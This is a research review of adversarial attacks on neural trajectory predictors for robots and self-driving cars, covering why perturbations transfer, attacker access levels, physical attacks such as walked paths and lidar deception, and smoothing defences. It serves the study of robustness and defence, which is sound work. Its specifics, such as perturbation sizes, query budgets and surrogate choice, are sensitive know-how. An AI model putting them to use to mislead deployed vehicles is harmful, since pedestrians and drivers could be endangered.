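*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why separately trained networks have similar gradients. The paper defines a useful feature as any pattern in the input that helps to predict the answer, and calls a useful feature brittle if a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, brittle or not, so networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same brittle ones.

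Their main experiment showed that adversarial perturbations contain information that also helps classify normal images. They altered each training image slightly so that a network mistook it for the next class in a fixed order, then gave the image that wrong label. To a person, every image in the new set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this set still classified 43.7 per cent of normal test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing among the ten classes. When the researchers trained five network designs on the mislabelled set, the first network's perturbations transferred most often to the designs that learned most from that set.

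A pedestrian's latest step fits the definition of a brittle feature well, because it predicts the next few seconds about as accurately as a neural network does, but an attacker can falsify it by moving one or two positions a few centimetres. The last-position account is therefore a version of the brittle-features account in which the shared feature is known. Saadatnejad and colleagues also mention that transfer between predictors might reveal brittle features learned from biases in the data.

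Not every adversarial perturbation uses such a feature. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked an image classifier and tested the altered images on four copies that differed only in their random starting weights. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 3/255 of its range, about 40 per cent of the successful perturbations had almost no effect on the copies. At 8/255, the share fell to 0.2 per cent. Small perturbations often exploited a quirk of one trained network, while larger ones nearly always changed something that all the copies used.

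If pedestrian predictors behave similarly, that is another reason transfer is more informative at 0.03 m than at 0.15 m. An attack at the smaller size could succeed by exploiting weaknesses peculiar to one network, so regular transfer would be good evidence of a shared feature. Nobody has retrained a pedestrian predictor from several random starts and tested perturbations across the copies. This would take little compute and would show how much transfer to expect when the design and data are identical.

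*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a more mechanical explanation. A network that has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions must overlap some of them, so an attacker can change one feature by perturbing another that overlaps with it. In small artificial networks, the researchers varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, each training run arranged the features differently, and 5 per cent of perturbations transferred. When correlations across all the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement in every run, 98 per cent transferred.

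Predictors may arrive at similar arrangements because the positions in a walk are highly correlated. However, the theory applies to networks that are short of dimensions, and one person's history is only 18 numbers, so it may not apply here. The researchers who proposed it claim that overlap is sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think overlap may be the main cause, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the mechanism.

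Work on image classifiers also suggests that transfer depends on how many features a network has to choose from. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary classifiers have almost no similarity in their sensitive input regions, and that perturbations from a standard attack transfer weakly between them. Classifiers trained to withstand attacks had more similar sensitive regions, even across different designs, and perturbations transferred better between them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes a similar result to such classifiers' use of features that relate to whole objects rather than textures or backgrounds. Trajectory predictors may resemble these classifiers, since a short list of positions offers few features to choose from.

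### No rule against collisions

Saadatnejad and colleagues propose two explanations, one of which is that the neural predictors have no built-in rule for avoiding collisions. If so, these models should forecast collisions after many kinds of disturbance, including those not designed as attacks, and models with such a rule should resist them.

An experiment in the same paper supports this. The researchers put two simulated pedestrians on paths that would cross at a chosen future step, added a little random noise to their histories, and ran each case 1,000 times. D-Pool and Social-LSTM both predicted many collisions, even though the noise was not chosen to cause them. In one case, Social-LSTM predicted a collision, while the social-force model slowed the pedestrians early enough to prevent one. However, the two neural networks failed most often at different future steps, so their weaknesses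 were similar but not identical.

Training does little to make the networks learn collision avoidance. Schöller and colleagues gave two networks the true future positions of each person's 12 nearest neighbours, which no real predictor could know. Both networks had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.44 m, slightly worse than the 0.42 and 0.41 m they achieved without any neighbour information. In one example, the predicted path went straight through people who were standing still.

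The lack of a rule against collisions explains why a forecast can run into someone, but not why a perturbation steers it there. For a collision-causing perturbation to transfer, the same altered history must steer both networks' forecasts towards a neighbour, so the networks must respond to it alike. The missing rule is also irrelevant to transfer between vehicle predictors, where researchers measured displacement error instead of collisions.

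The social-force model's resistance fits the last-position account as well as it fits the missing-rule account, because a walker in that model returns to a desired velocity with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. If the attacker moves the last two positions by e in opposite directions, as in the worked example, but the desired velocity stays correct, the false step adds 2e per 0.4 seconds, or 5e per second, to the walker's velocity. As this error fades, it shifts the forecast by 5e × 0.5 = 2.5e. The false starting position adds another e, for a total of 3.5e, compared with 25e for the constant-velocity model. The social-force model could therefore avoid most of the induced collisions even without repulsion between people.

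Whether the error from an altered history fades in the social-force model depends on where the model gets its desired velocity. If it uses the velocity at the last observed step, the error never fades, so the repulsion between pedestrians must be what prevents the collisions. Running the model on the same altered histories with the repulsion switched off would show whether the repulsion or the fading of the error prevents them.

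### Histories unlike the training data

The other explanation from Saadatnejad and colleagues is that small datasets leave much of the input space unexplored, and the attack finds histories there that the network never learned to handle. If so, larger and more varied training sets should make predictors more robust. Models trained on the large Argoverse 2 dataset did deteriorate least in the STEP experiment, but they were also the least accurate to begin with.

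A lack of constraint from the training data does not fully explain transfer. Where the data impose no constraint, separately trained networks can behave differently, so a perturbation that exploits one network should often fail on another. It would work on both only if something else, such as a similar design, made them extrapolate in the same way. This is conceivable for four recurrent predictors, but their similar design would then be much of the explanation.

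Some perturbations also look familiar. A turn of 3 degrees at the last step is well within what people do. Paths that jitter back and forth over several steps are more likely to look unfamiliar, and comparing the altered histories with the nearest real ones would show how common such paths are.

The fine-tuning experiment on D-Pool gives this account mixed support. As the account predicts, further training on adversarial histories cut the network's collision rate under attack by more than half. But further training on randomly altered histories barely changed the rate, even though they also covered more of the space around the recordings.

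### Learning from the same recordings

The predictors may share a weakness simply because they learned from the same walks. If so, perturbations should transfer less well between models trained on different recordings. In an experiment by Demontis and colleagues, perturbations transferred between models that had no training images in common, but both training sets came from the same collection and could still have been similar. Splitting the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings in half would likewise leave the same streets, camera angles and method of extracting positions on both sides. A better test would use recordings made in different places by different teams.

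The results for the vehicle predictor ADAPT are evidence against shared data as the main cause of transfer, because a shared design affected transfer far more than shared recordings did.

A larger study of deepfake detectors shows how to separate the two influences. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then compared groups of source-target pairs that differed in only one respect. Under one attack, sharing a design had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 22 percentage points. Under another, shared pretraining and shared training data mattered most, raising it by 21 and 19 points.

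However, attacks could succeed without a shared design or fully shared data. The researchers also let an imaginary attacker choose the most effective source and attack for each image, but excluded every source that had the target's design or its complete set of manipulated training images. This attacker still succeeded on 64 per cent of images.

The same plan would be feasible for pedestrian predictors because they are small networks. Four designs, each trained on three separate collections of recordings, would give 12 models and 132 ordered pairs. Since the answer for deepfake detectors depended on the attack, it would be wise to use at least two attacks, one aimed at causing collisions and one at increasing displacement error.

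### Coordinates measured from the last position

Developers often give a network each position relative to the person's last observed position, so that it doesn't have to learn every location separately. In such a model, moving the last position by e changes the other eight relative positions by −e and moves the starting point of the forecast by e.

Measuring positions relative to the last one can make the last position look important even if the latest step is not. Suppose the network responds to each of the eight relative positions with a typical strength s, in unrelated directions. Moving an older position changes only one relative position, with an effect of about s. Moving the last position changes all eight, and their combined effect is typically √8 · s, or about 2.8 times as large. If this explanation is correct, the sensitivity should move with the origin, so measuring from the first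 position instead would make the first position more influential.

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) provides some indirect support from general forecasting. One model it tested, Moirai, was sensitive to the same input positions across different datasets, possibly because it receives its input in blocks. The input format may therefore affect which points are most useful to an attacker.

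The choice of origin cannot fully explain why pedestrian predictors rely on the latest step, because the networks that Schöller and colleagues analysed received displacements, which have no common origin, and still relied mostly on the latest one. For predictors that use relative positions, the choice of origin may add to a real dependence on the latest step. Retraining one of them with a different origin would show how much it adds.

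### Crowded scenes

In a dense crowd, a forecast path that is wrong in any direction may collide with somebody. A perturbation would then seem to transfer even if it had only disturbed the target model's forecast. Schöller and colleagues count an average of 11.34 neighbours per person in the ETH and UCY recordings, or about 136 opportunities for a collision over twelve future steps. If crowding were the main explanation, random noise should cause nearly as many collisions as transferred perturbations do.

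In the noise test, D-Pool's forecasts missed everyone in most cases. The noise was about 0.2 m per position, which would shift a constant-velocity model's final predicted position by about 3.5 m on average. If D-Pool extends the latest step in the same way, its forecasts must have moved by metres and still avoided collisions, which is strong evidence against crowding as the explanation. Alternatively, D-Pool may dampen the noise, perhaps by averaging over several steps, in which case it depends less on the latest step than it would under the last-position account. Publishing how far D-Pool's forecasts moved in the test would show which explanation is right.

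Crowded scenes could still inflate the transfer rates. A perturbation may steer the source model's forecast into one neighbour and the target model's into another, and both count as collisions in the matrix. Researchers could check how often the target's collision involves the same neighbour as the source's, at about the same time. A high proportion of such matches would be much better evidence of a shared weakness than the collision rate alone.

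### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the missing controls need only the models and data that researchers already have.

| Experiment | Explanation it tests | Result that would favour the last-position account |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise of the same size as the transferred perturbations to every target | Crowded scenes, general fragility | Noise causes few collisions, and most of them come from noise on the last two positions |
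| Train source and target on recordings from different places | Shared training data | Transfer stays about as strong |
| Bar perturbations from the last two positions | Weaknesses in the rest of the history | Transferred perturbations do no better than noise |
| Measure the similarity of the predictors' gradients | Shared sensitivity in general | High similarity that disappears when the last two positions are left out |
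| Measure coordinates from another position | Choice of origin | The last two positions remain the most influential |

The most direct test would be to leave the last two positions unperturbed. In the worked example, this would make the attack on the constant-velocity model impossible, but 12 per cent of the damage to the 80/20 mix and 62 per cent of the damage to the fitted line would remain. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they fixed a car's current state, but only for direct attacks. If the damage that remained in their test transferred between models as readily as the rest, something other than the last positions would have to explain that part of the transfer.

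To compare two models' gradients, researchers would need to compute them for the same quantity, such as the sideways movement of the final forecast. S-ATTack chooses a neighbour separately for each source model, so two similar predictors could have opposite gradients merely because one search targeted a neighbour on the left and the other a neighbour on the right. Researchers would also need to allow for chance, since the cosine between two random directions in 18 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.24.

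Comparing each network's gradient with the constant-velocity model's would also be useful. If two networks' gradients each had a cosine of 0.9 with that model's gradient, their cosine with each other would be at least 0.62. Dependence on the latest step would then be enough to explain much of the transfer between them.

### How far transfer supports the last-position account

Strong transfer between two predictors shows that they weight positions alike, but not which positions they weight most. An example is a pair of predictors that each fit a straight line, one to all nine positions and the other to the latest eight. Perturbations made for the nine-position line do 98 per cent of the possible damage to the eight-position line, and those made for the eight-position line do 78 per cent of the possible damage to the nine-position line. Yet both predictors spread their weight over all the positions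 they use, so neither depends especially on the last two.

The transfer results count to some extent against the last-position account. If all four pedestrian predictors mainly extended the latest step, perturbations should transfer well between every pair, but the share of the direct damage that transfers ranges from 38 to about 100 per cent. The lowest figure is for perturbations made on Social-LSTM and tested on Social-GAN. This is hard to explain on the last-position account, because Social-GAN is the only one of the four for which a removal test has shown that older positions hardly matter, so perturbations that falsify the latest step should work on it.

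Three differences could reconcile these results. The version of Social-GAN in the removal test ignored neighbours, the perturbations made on Social-LSTM were probably smaller than the others, and the neighbours' forecasts may change differently in the two models. All three concern collisions between several people, which the simple account of one extended step leaves out.

The evidence that these models depend on the last positions therefore comes almost entirely from the sensitivity and removal tests. Transfer shows that the pedestrian predictors share weaknesses, which is what we would expect if they all depended on the last positions. But a shared dependence on any other part of the history would have produced the same result.

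## What transfer means for an attacker who cannot see the model

An attacker can exploit transfer without knowing what causes it. But in the transfer tests, the researchers had advantages that an outsider would lack. They knew where everyone in the scene was, and they fed the altered positions directly into the target model. An attacker on the street would have to make the machine's sensors register those positions, and the machine would make a new forecast several times a second.

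### Levels of access

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* sorts attacks simply into white-box and black-box ones. For trajectory predictors it helps to separate four levels of access:

| What the attacker has | How the attacker finds a perturbation | What this requires with a deployed robot or vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Follows the gradient | A leak, open-source software, or an identical machine to take apart |
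| Numerical outputs | Tries many histories and compares the forecasts | A way to feed in histories and read out forecasts |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | Tries many histories and notes which ones cause a failure | Many repeats of the same scene, with a visible sign of failure |
| A surrogate only | Attacks the surrogate and relies on transfer | No access to the target, but a good guess at what kind of model it uses |

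Outsiders normally can't query the predictor in a robot or self-driving car. The predictor receives positions from the software that tracks nearby people and vehicles, and passes its forecasts to the planner, which chooses the route. A bystander sees only how the machine moves.

A determined attacker may get better access than that. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* that an attacker could trick the manufacturer's engineers into revealing the models, or could reverse-engineer an identical vehicle. Open-source driving software makes this easier. Cao and colleagues justify their white-box tests by Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. On this view, white-box tests are the right way to judge a defence,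 even if few real attackers have that knowledge.

### Attacks that use only the model's outputs

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues, also tests its attack without gradients, using particle swarm optimization. This method moves a group of candidate perturbations through the space of allowed shifts, drawing each one towards the best solutions found so far. With ten candidates and at most 100 rounds, the search evaluates up to about 1,000 perturbations per attack.

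On the Apolloscape recordings, this search raised the prediction error of all three models about as much as the gradient-based attack did. The researchers attribute this to the small search space. The gradient-based attack still found smaller perturbations, because the gradient steers it away from changes that don't increase the error.

Hiding a predictor's parameters seems to give little protection when histories have six positions and an attacker can still read the forecasts. Cao and colleagues call black-box optimization slow and unreliable, but they are describing a different attack, AdvSim.

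Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, reduced the information further. Their search learns only whether each altered history makes the model fail. It tries random paths near the original until one causes a failure, and then repeats two kinds of move:

1. A sideways step changes the path while keeping it about as far from the original as before.
2. A forward step brings the path closer to the original.

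The search keeps a step only if the model still fails. It therefore moves along the boundary between failure and success until it can get no closer to the original input.

In one set of tests, the attack succeeded if the altered path satisfied a model of vehicle motion and made the forecast deviate by an average of more than 2 m to one side, or more than 3 m forwards or backwards. It succeeded in 76 to 81 per cent of cases against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without a map, and in 41 per cent against Trajectron++ with a map. In another set of tests, the attack multiplied the average displacement error (ADE) by between 1.9 and 4.2.

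Li and colleagues gave every method a budget of 1,000 queries per scene, although one of their illustrated attacks ran to 2,007. Most of the improvement came within the first 300 queries. They found that their method outperformed particle swarm optimization, but they limited the other methods to perturbations of the size their own attack had found, which could have put those methods at a disadvantage.

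The yes-or-no signal also requires knowing both the model's forecast and the path the vehicle actually took afterwards, because the researchers compared the two to produce it. Someone watching a deployed car would not know the forecast or, at the time of the attack, the path. The nearest visible sign of failure would be the car braking or swerving, which could have many other causes.

Repetition is an even bigger obstacle. A history in the Apolloscape tests covers about three seconds, so acting out 1,000 of them would take about 50 minutes, and everyone nearby would have to return to the same positions each time. A query attack is therefore practical mainly for someone with a copy of the system to experiment on. Li and colleagues write that their approach improves transferability between systems, but they report no test of applying a perturbation found on one model to another.

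### What an attacker with only a surrogate needs

An attacker who relies on transfer doesn't need to query the target model, but must choose a suitable surrogate. The vehicle results suggest that the surrogate should use the same type of network as the target, as well as similar inputs and training data, since transfer was strong between versions of one network and often weak between different networks.

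Software updates give an attacker one realistic way to get a close surrogate. *Beyond Crash* considers an attacker who has obtained one version of a driving model while the target car runs another. Its tests used image patches rather than altered paths, but the same situation could arise with a trajectory predictor. If a manufacturer retrained its predictor after a leak but kept the same architecture, the new version would probably still be vulnerable to attacks developed on the leaked one.

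A less similar surrogate gives weaker results. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues developed an attack that makes a self-driving car forecast that a parked car will pull out in front of it. On 50 recorded scenes, the attack caused predicted collisions in 64 per cent of cases with the predictor it was designed for. The rate fell to 26 per cent when they applied the same attack to AgentFormer.

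Even this overstates what the surrogate contributed, because a cruder method that tried random arrangements and kept the most effective ones caused predicted collisions in 14 per cent of cases on AgentFormer. The researchers also describe changing only the predictor, whereas a real target would probably use a different object detector and tracker too.

The attacker must know where other people and vehicles are, because the predictor takes them into account. For vehicles, rough knowledge seems to be enough. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who observed a scene for three seconds, forecast how everyone else would move over the next three, and used those forecasts to plan the altered path. In 75 scenes with GRIP++, the resulting errors were 95 per cent as large as when the attacker knew the others' true paths.

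That result may not carry over to attacks meant to cause collisions between pedestrians. The vehicle attack increases the error in one forecast, and the researchers found that its effect hardly depended on how many other vehicles were present. S-ATTack steers a forecast to within 0.2 m of a particular neighbour, so it could fail if the attacker misjudges that neighbour's path by half a metre.

The attacker also may not know exactly when the robot records the person's positions. Suppose a perturbation moves the second-to-last position 3 cm to the right and the last one 3 cm to the left, creating a false sideways step of 6 cm. If the robot records the positions 0.2 seconds earlier than the attacker assumed, and the person moves steadily between the planned points, the false step shrinks to 1.5 cm.

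### Acting out the path or misleading the sensors

The altered history can reach the predictor either because a person or vehicle follows the altered path or because interference makes the sensors report positions nobody occupied.

Following the path requires precision but no technical access to the machine. In the white-box tests on the four recurrent pedestrian predictors, the average shift was only 3 to 6 cm per position. A person would struggle to walk a path at a set pace with that accuracy. A computer-controlled vehicle could do better, and Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could steer by software. Lou and colleagues still consider it hard to drive a precomputed path exactly. They add that such paths usually assume a particular speed for the target vehicle.

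Errors in locating people, which Saadatnejad and colleagues put at more than 0.2 m on average, make precision even harder because they change the history the attacker has prepared. They also help the attacker, since nobody could identify a history as altered just because it is a few centimetres off.

How much tracking errors weaken the attack depends on how they vary over time. With a constant-velocity model, independent random errors of about 0.2 m per position would move the end of the forecast by about 3.5 m on average, while deliberate shifts of 3 cm would move it by 0.75 m. If the tracker instead placed the person 0.2 m too far left in every frame, the last observed step would not change and the attack would still work.

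Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, tested how random noise affects vehicle attacks. Their attack steers the forecast towards a false path chosen in advance. On Apolloscape, GRIP++'s forecasts were on average 0.14 m from the chosen path without noise and only 0.20 m from it with noise. But the noise was very small, moving each position by no more than 2 per cent of the average distance between positions, or about 1 cm for a pedestrian covering 0.52 m per step.

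Interfering with the sensors can produce larger changes. Lou and colleagues placed ordinary objects near a parked car, which distorted its outline in the data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The self-driving software then misjudged the car's position and heading, and predicted that it would move. Most of the position errors were within 1 m in each direction, but still many times larger than the pedestrian perturbations.

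This gives the attacker less control. Someone who walks or drives can in principle choose any feasible path, but someone who places an object near a parked car has to rely on the errors the detector makes. Lou and colleagues therefore had to search for arrangements that produced errors close to the ones they wanted. They report collision rates of up to 63 per cent on recorded scenes, and their attack also worked on a real test car at various speeds.

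This is the strongest physical evidence that a predictor can be attacked from outside the vehicle. The researchers assumed full knowledge of the detector, tracker and predictor, so it is not evidence of transfer. An attacker with only surrogates would need to cause the same error even if all three components differ from the surrogates.

### Paths that nobody could follow

Many perturbations that work on recorded data would be impossible to act out. Cao and colleagues found that 9 to 14 per cent of the paths produced by Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues' earlier attack turned more sharply than a car can. When they replaced the attack's limits with realistic ones, it raised AgentFormer's ADE from 1.83 m to only 1.88 m, compared with 2.34 m under the original limits.

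Attacks can still work within realistic limits. The paper's own attack, AdvDO, stayed within those limits and raised the same model's ADE to 3.39 m. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 of the altered paths and, on average, judged only about two to break traffic rules.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss of effectiveness. They attacked Trajectron++ using 1,024 left turns recorded in a driving simulator. The table shows the ADE for attacks designed to maximize it:

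| What the attacker may change | ADE (m) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 |
| Positions | 4.05 |
| Positions, with limits taken from the dataset | 3.07 |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.03 |
| Acceleration and steering, with the later path kept close to the original | 0.25 |

The attacks on positions required average accelerations of more than three times gravity and turns with a radius of under 5 cm. In the last row, the driver must also remain able to complete the original left turn, because otherwise the altered history may commit the car to a different manoeuvre, and a forecast that looks wrong may be correct. Under this condition, the attack still doubles the normal error, but this adds only about 14 cm.

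These figures come from one model and one type of manoeuvre, and the dataset included some collisions with extreme accelerations, which made the limits in the third row too loose. The recordings also had a position every 0.1 seconds, and the interval makes a large difference. If an attacker moves the last two positions by e in opposite directions, the extra acceleration is

3e / (time between positions)²

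For shifts of 3 cm, this acceleration is 9 m/s² at intervals of 0.1 seconds but only 0.56 m/s² at the 0.4 seconds usual for pedestrians. A car could barely manage 9 m/s², while a person could easily produce 0.56 m/s² by stepping slightly to one side. The physical objection is therefore weaker for the small pedestrian perturbations than for attacks on vehicles. It would be stronger if the robot recorded people's positions more often than the standard datasets do.

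### Misleading several forecasts in a row

A planner receives a new forecast every fraction of a second, so a false forecast that disappears at the next update may have little effect. To cause a sustained reaction, the attacker needs one continuous path that misleads the predictor at every update.

On Apolloscape, Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations designed for a single forecast raised the ADE by 239 per cent, while a single path designed to mislead every forecast over three seconds raised it by 142 per cent. The average sideways deviation fell more sharply, from 2.49 m to 0.95 m, and the share of deviations larger than half a lane width fell from 53.6 to 22 per cent.

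The constant-velocity model shows why. Let sₜ be the sideways shift at time t, with a limit of e in either direction. The model extends the false step sₜ − sₜ₋₁. Over n successive forecasts, these false steps add up to sₙ − s₀, which cannot exceed 2e, so their average is at most 2e/n.

With a single forecast, the attacker can shift the twelfth predicted position by up to 25e, where e is the perturbation limit. Over six forecasts, the average shift in any one direction cannot exceed e + 12 × 2e/6 = 5e. If e is 0.2 m, the maximum is 5 m for a single forecast and 1 m for the average over six.

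An attacker who only wants large errors, whatever their direction, can avoid this limit by alternating between left and right movements. Each forecast is then wrong by the full 25e, but the error switches sides with each update. This fits the Apolloscape results, in which the general error fell less than the deviation to one side. A planner would probably respond more strongly to a steady false turn than to a forecast that alternates.

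Attacks on the latest position alone are especially short-lived. Lou and colleagues chose to concentrate on it after testing each of five observed states separately. They measured how close AgentFormer's forecast for the parked car came to the self-driving car's planned path. The average distance was 6.3 m without an attack, 5.9 m when they altered the oldest state, and 3.9 m when they altered the latest one. (This is further evidence that predictors depend on the last observed positions.)

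Yu and colleagues argue that a change to a single frame is easy to filter out because it disagrees with the rest of the history. A tracker that weights each new measurement at 40 per cent and relies on earlier frames for the rest would pass on only 40 per cent of a sudden jump. Yu and colleagues did not test a filter, but they measured how long the effect lasts. Over four successive time steps, the attack by Lou and colleagues caused predicted collisions in 10 to 42 per cent of cases, compared with 38 to 64 per cent for Yu and colleagues' version, which targets five successive frames.

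The single-frame attack also depended heavily on the target car's exact position. When the car was 0.1 m from the expected point, the false forecast was on average 10.3 m from its planned path, compared with 8.9 m without an attack. The multi-frame attack kept most of its effect when the car was up to 1 m from that point.

All the persistence results in this section are for white-box attacks. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues measured transfer only for single forecasts, so it is unknown how much of a transferred effect would persist over several updates. Persistence and transfer could conflict, because requiring a path to mislead six forecasts leaves less freedom to find a perturbation that also works on an unfamiliar model.

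### From a predicted collision to a real one

The collisions in the pedestrian tests exist only in the forecasts, and the tests include no robot that reacts to those forecasts. An attack would cause real harm only if a robot's planner used the false forecast, chose a dangerous response, and failed to correct it in time.

A false alarm most often leads to unnecessary braking. In one case studied by Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues, a car driving straight ahead appeared to be changing lanes. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the self-driving car would have braked at 12 m/s², hard enough to risk being hit from behind. The researchers also reproduced a false lane change in a simulator running Apollo 6.0, and the simulated car braked. They do not state what access to Apollo's predictor they used to design the other car's path, so it is unclear whether a surrogate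 would have been enough.

Cao and colleagues counted collisions in simulations of 150 scenes. They used two planners, one based on fixed rules and the other on optimizing the car's movements:

| Planner | Collisions with a fixed six-second plan | Collisions when replanning every 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | 12 |
| Optimizing | 10 | 7 |

Replanning prevented more than half of the rule-based planner's collisions and about a third of the other planner's. The remaining collisions may overstate the danger, because the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake or swerve in response. Direct attacks can cause collisions in simulation, but far less often than they cause large prediction errors.

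The opposite failure, in which the predictor misses a real collision, could be more dangerous. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues designed histories after which the attacker's car would hit the self-driving car, but the forecast still looked harmless. More than 70 per cent of the resulting paths ended in a collision, and the forecasts covered only the 1.2 seconds before it.

In the versions that a real car could drive, the histories differed from the originals by only 2 to 3 cm on average, and the forecasts were about as accurate as usual for the original manoeuvre. The driver's later actions caused the collision. This is little evidence of a weakness specific to Trajectron++, because any predictor would struggle to distinguish two drivers with nearly identical pasts and different intentions. The same attack would probably work on almost every predictor, without a surrogate.

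### Choosing what the model predicts

An attacker has many ways to make a forecast wrong, but far fewer ways to produce a particular false forecast, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road at a certain moment.

Tan and colleagues show that an attacker with full knowledge of the model can steer its forecasts towards chosen false paths. The false paths averaged between 0.9 and 2.7 m from the true ones, and the altered histories brought the forecasts to within 0.03 to 0.28 m of the false paths. They gave more weight to the later positions, since an attacker may care more about where the forecast ends than how it gets there.

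The search took between 13 and 162 seconds per path, too long for a scene that changes in seconds. Limiting it to ten rounds cut this to between 4 and 39 seconds but reduced accuracy somewhat. The researchers suggest that an attacker could instead prepare a library of paths in advance. They did not test whether the altered histories produce the same false forecast in another model.

There are reasons to expect weaker transfer. In the earlier worked example, a perturbation made for the constant-velocity model moved the forecast of the 80/20 mix 71 per cent as far as it moved the constant-velocity forecast. An attacker who aimed to move the forecast by 2 m would therefore move it by about 1.4 m. That is enough if the attacker wants any large error, but it misses a chosen point by 0.6 m, three times the collision distance used in the pedestrian tests.

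Existing transfer tests provide only partial evidence because they don't show how often a second model makes the specific false forecast that the attacker wanted. S-ATTack aims for a collision with a particular neighbour, but the matrix counts a collision with any neighbour. The vehicle scores of Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues average errors in four chosen directions with the two general measures of error.

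### Which attackers the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for the threat from an attacker who can obtain the target's software or closely related software. White-box attacks work on every neural predictor tested so far, query attacks do nearly as well on short histories, and perturbations transfer well between versions of the same network. A company that uses a published architecture should therefore not rely on secrecy for protection. Keeping the parameters private makes an attack harder, but an attacker can train a similar network, and the company cannot easily change the architecture in every machine it has sold.

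An attacker who knows only that the target uses some neural predictor has much less to rely on. Among the recurrent pedestrian models, a randomly chosen surrogate would have worked well on average, but those models shared their training data and received the altered positions exactly as planned. For vehicles, the attack could do almost full damage or almost none depending on the surrogate, and the attacker could not know beforehand which to expect.

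The researchers ran the transfer tests on recorded data, so none of the tests shows that an attack would work reliably on a deployed system. No one appears to have published a test that computed an altered path on a surrogate predictor and then used it against a deployed robot or vehicle. Lou and colleagues came closest in physical realism, with a test car, and Yu and colleagues came closest in the attacker's lack of knowledge, with their AgentFormer test.

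A feasible next experiment would combine the two. Researchers could compute paths on a surrogate, have people walk them in front of a robot whose predictor the researchers had not seen, and compare the robot's reactions with those to ordinary walks that look equally irregular. If an attack failed, positions recorded from the robot's own tracker would show whether the perturbation was lost in sensing or reached the predictor but did not transfer.

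## Defences and whether they remove the shared weakness

A developer can defend a predictor by cleaning up the observed path, changing how the network trains, giving it more information, or combining several forecasts. Nearly all published tests of these defences use white-box attacks on the defended model.

In principle, a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred perturbation of the same size, because an attacker who knows the defence could always reuse a perturbation made for another model. But if a defence makes the gradients misleading without making the forecasts more stable, projected gradient descent may find only weak perturbations, while one computed on an undefended model still works. Transferred perturbations are therefore a useful check on any defence that does well in a white-box test.

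### Smoothing the observed path

Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-order polynomial to each altered path before D-Pool received it, which lowered the collision rate under attack from 88.0 to 61.6 per cent. When they also smoothed the perturbation after every round of the search, the rate rose to 72.0 per cent.

The 61.6 per cent is in effect a transfer result. The source was D-Pool without smoothing, and the target was the same network with smoothing in front of it. An attacker who had an exact copy of the network but did not know about the smoothing would still have succeeded in most cases.

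Smoothing replaces each position with a mixture of nearby ones, so the forecast depends on more positions and a single false one matters less. One way to smooth a path is to fit a curve to it, but a curve with five coefficients can follow nine positions closely. If the last position moves, the last point on the curve moves 96 per cent as far. Bahari and colleagues found that fitting such a curve removed at most a tenth of the random noise they had added to pedestrian paths. A Wiener filter, which separates signal from noise by frequency, removed between a quarter and a third.

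The constant-velocity model illustrates a benefit and a drawback of smoothing. In the table below, the model extends the last step of a smoothed path, and the attacker can move each of nine positions by up to e. The "old" perturbation moves the last two positions in opposite directions, while the "adapted" one is the strongest possible against each type of smoothing. The last column shows the error at the twelfth step for someone who has actually turned 90 degrees and taken one 0.5 m step in the new direction.

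| Smoothing | Shift from old perturbation | Shift from adapted perturbation | Error after a real turn (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25e | 25e | 0 |
| Fourth-order polynomial | 15.6e | 31.9e | 1.6 |
| Average of three neighbouring positions, last one unchanged | 13e | 17e | 2.8 |
| Straight line through all nine | 0.3e | 5.4e | 8.4 |

The polynomial weakens the old perturbation by more than a third, but an attacker who accounts for it can do more damage than before. Heavier smoothing does protect the predictor, but it makes the forecast slower to follow a real turn, as the fitted line discussed earlier does.

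Saadatnejad and colleagues explain that their second attack stayed below 88 per cent because it could use only smooth perturbations. In the constant-velocity example, that restriction barely weakens the attack, because a fourth-order curve can go from −0.97e to e over the last two positions and pass through the smoothing unchanged, which shifts the forecast by 24.6e. A search without the restriction might therefore have exceeded 72.0 per cent.

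For vehicles, *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* reports tests of a three-position average against an attacker who knows about it. The table shows the average change in prediction error on the Apolloscape recordings:

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on normal paths |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smooth only paths that look adversarial | −12% | +6% |
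| Retrain with smoothing and random perturbations | −26% | +11% |

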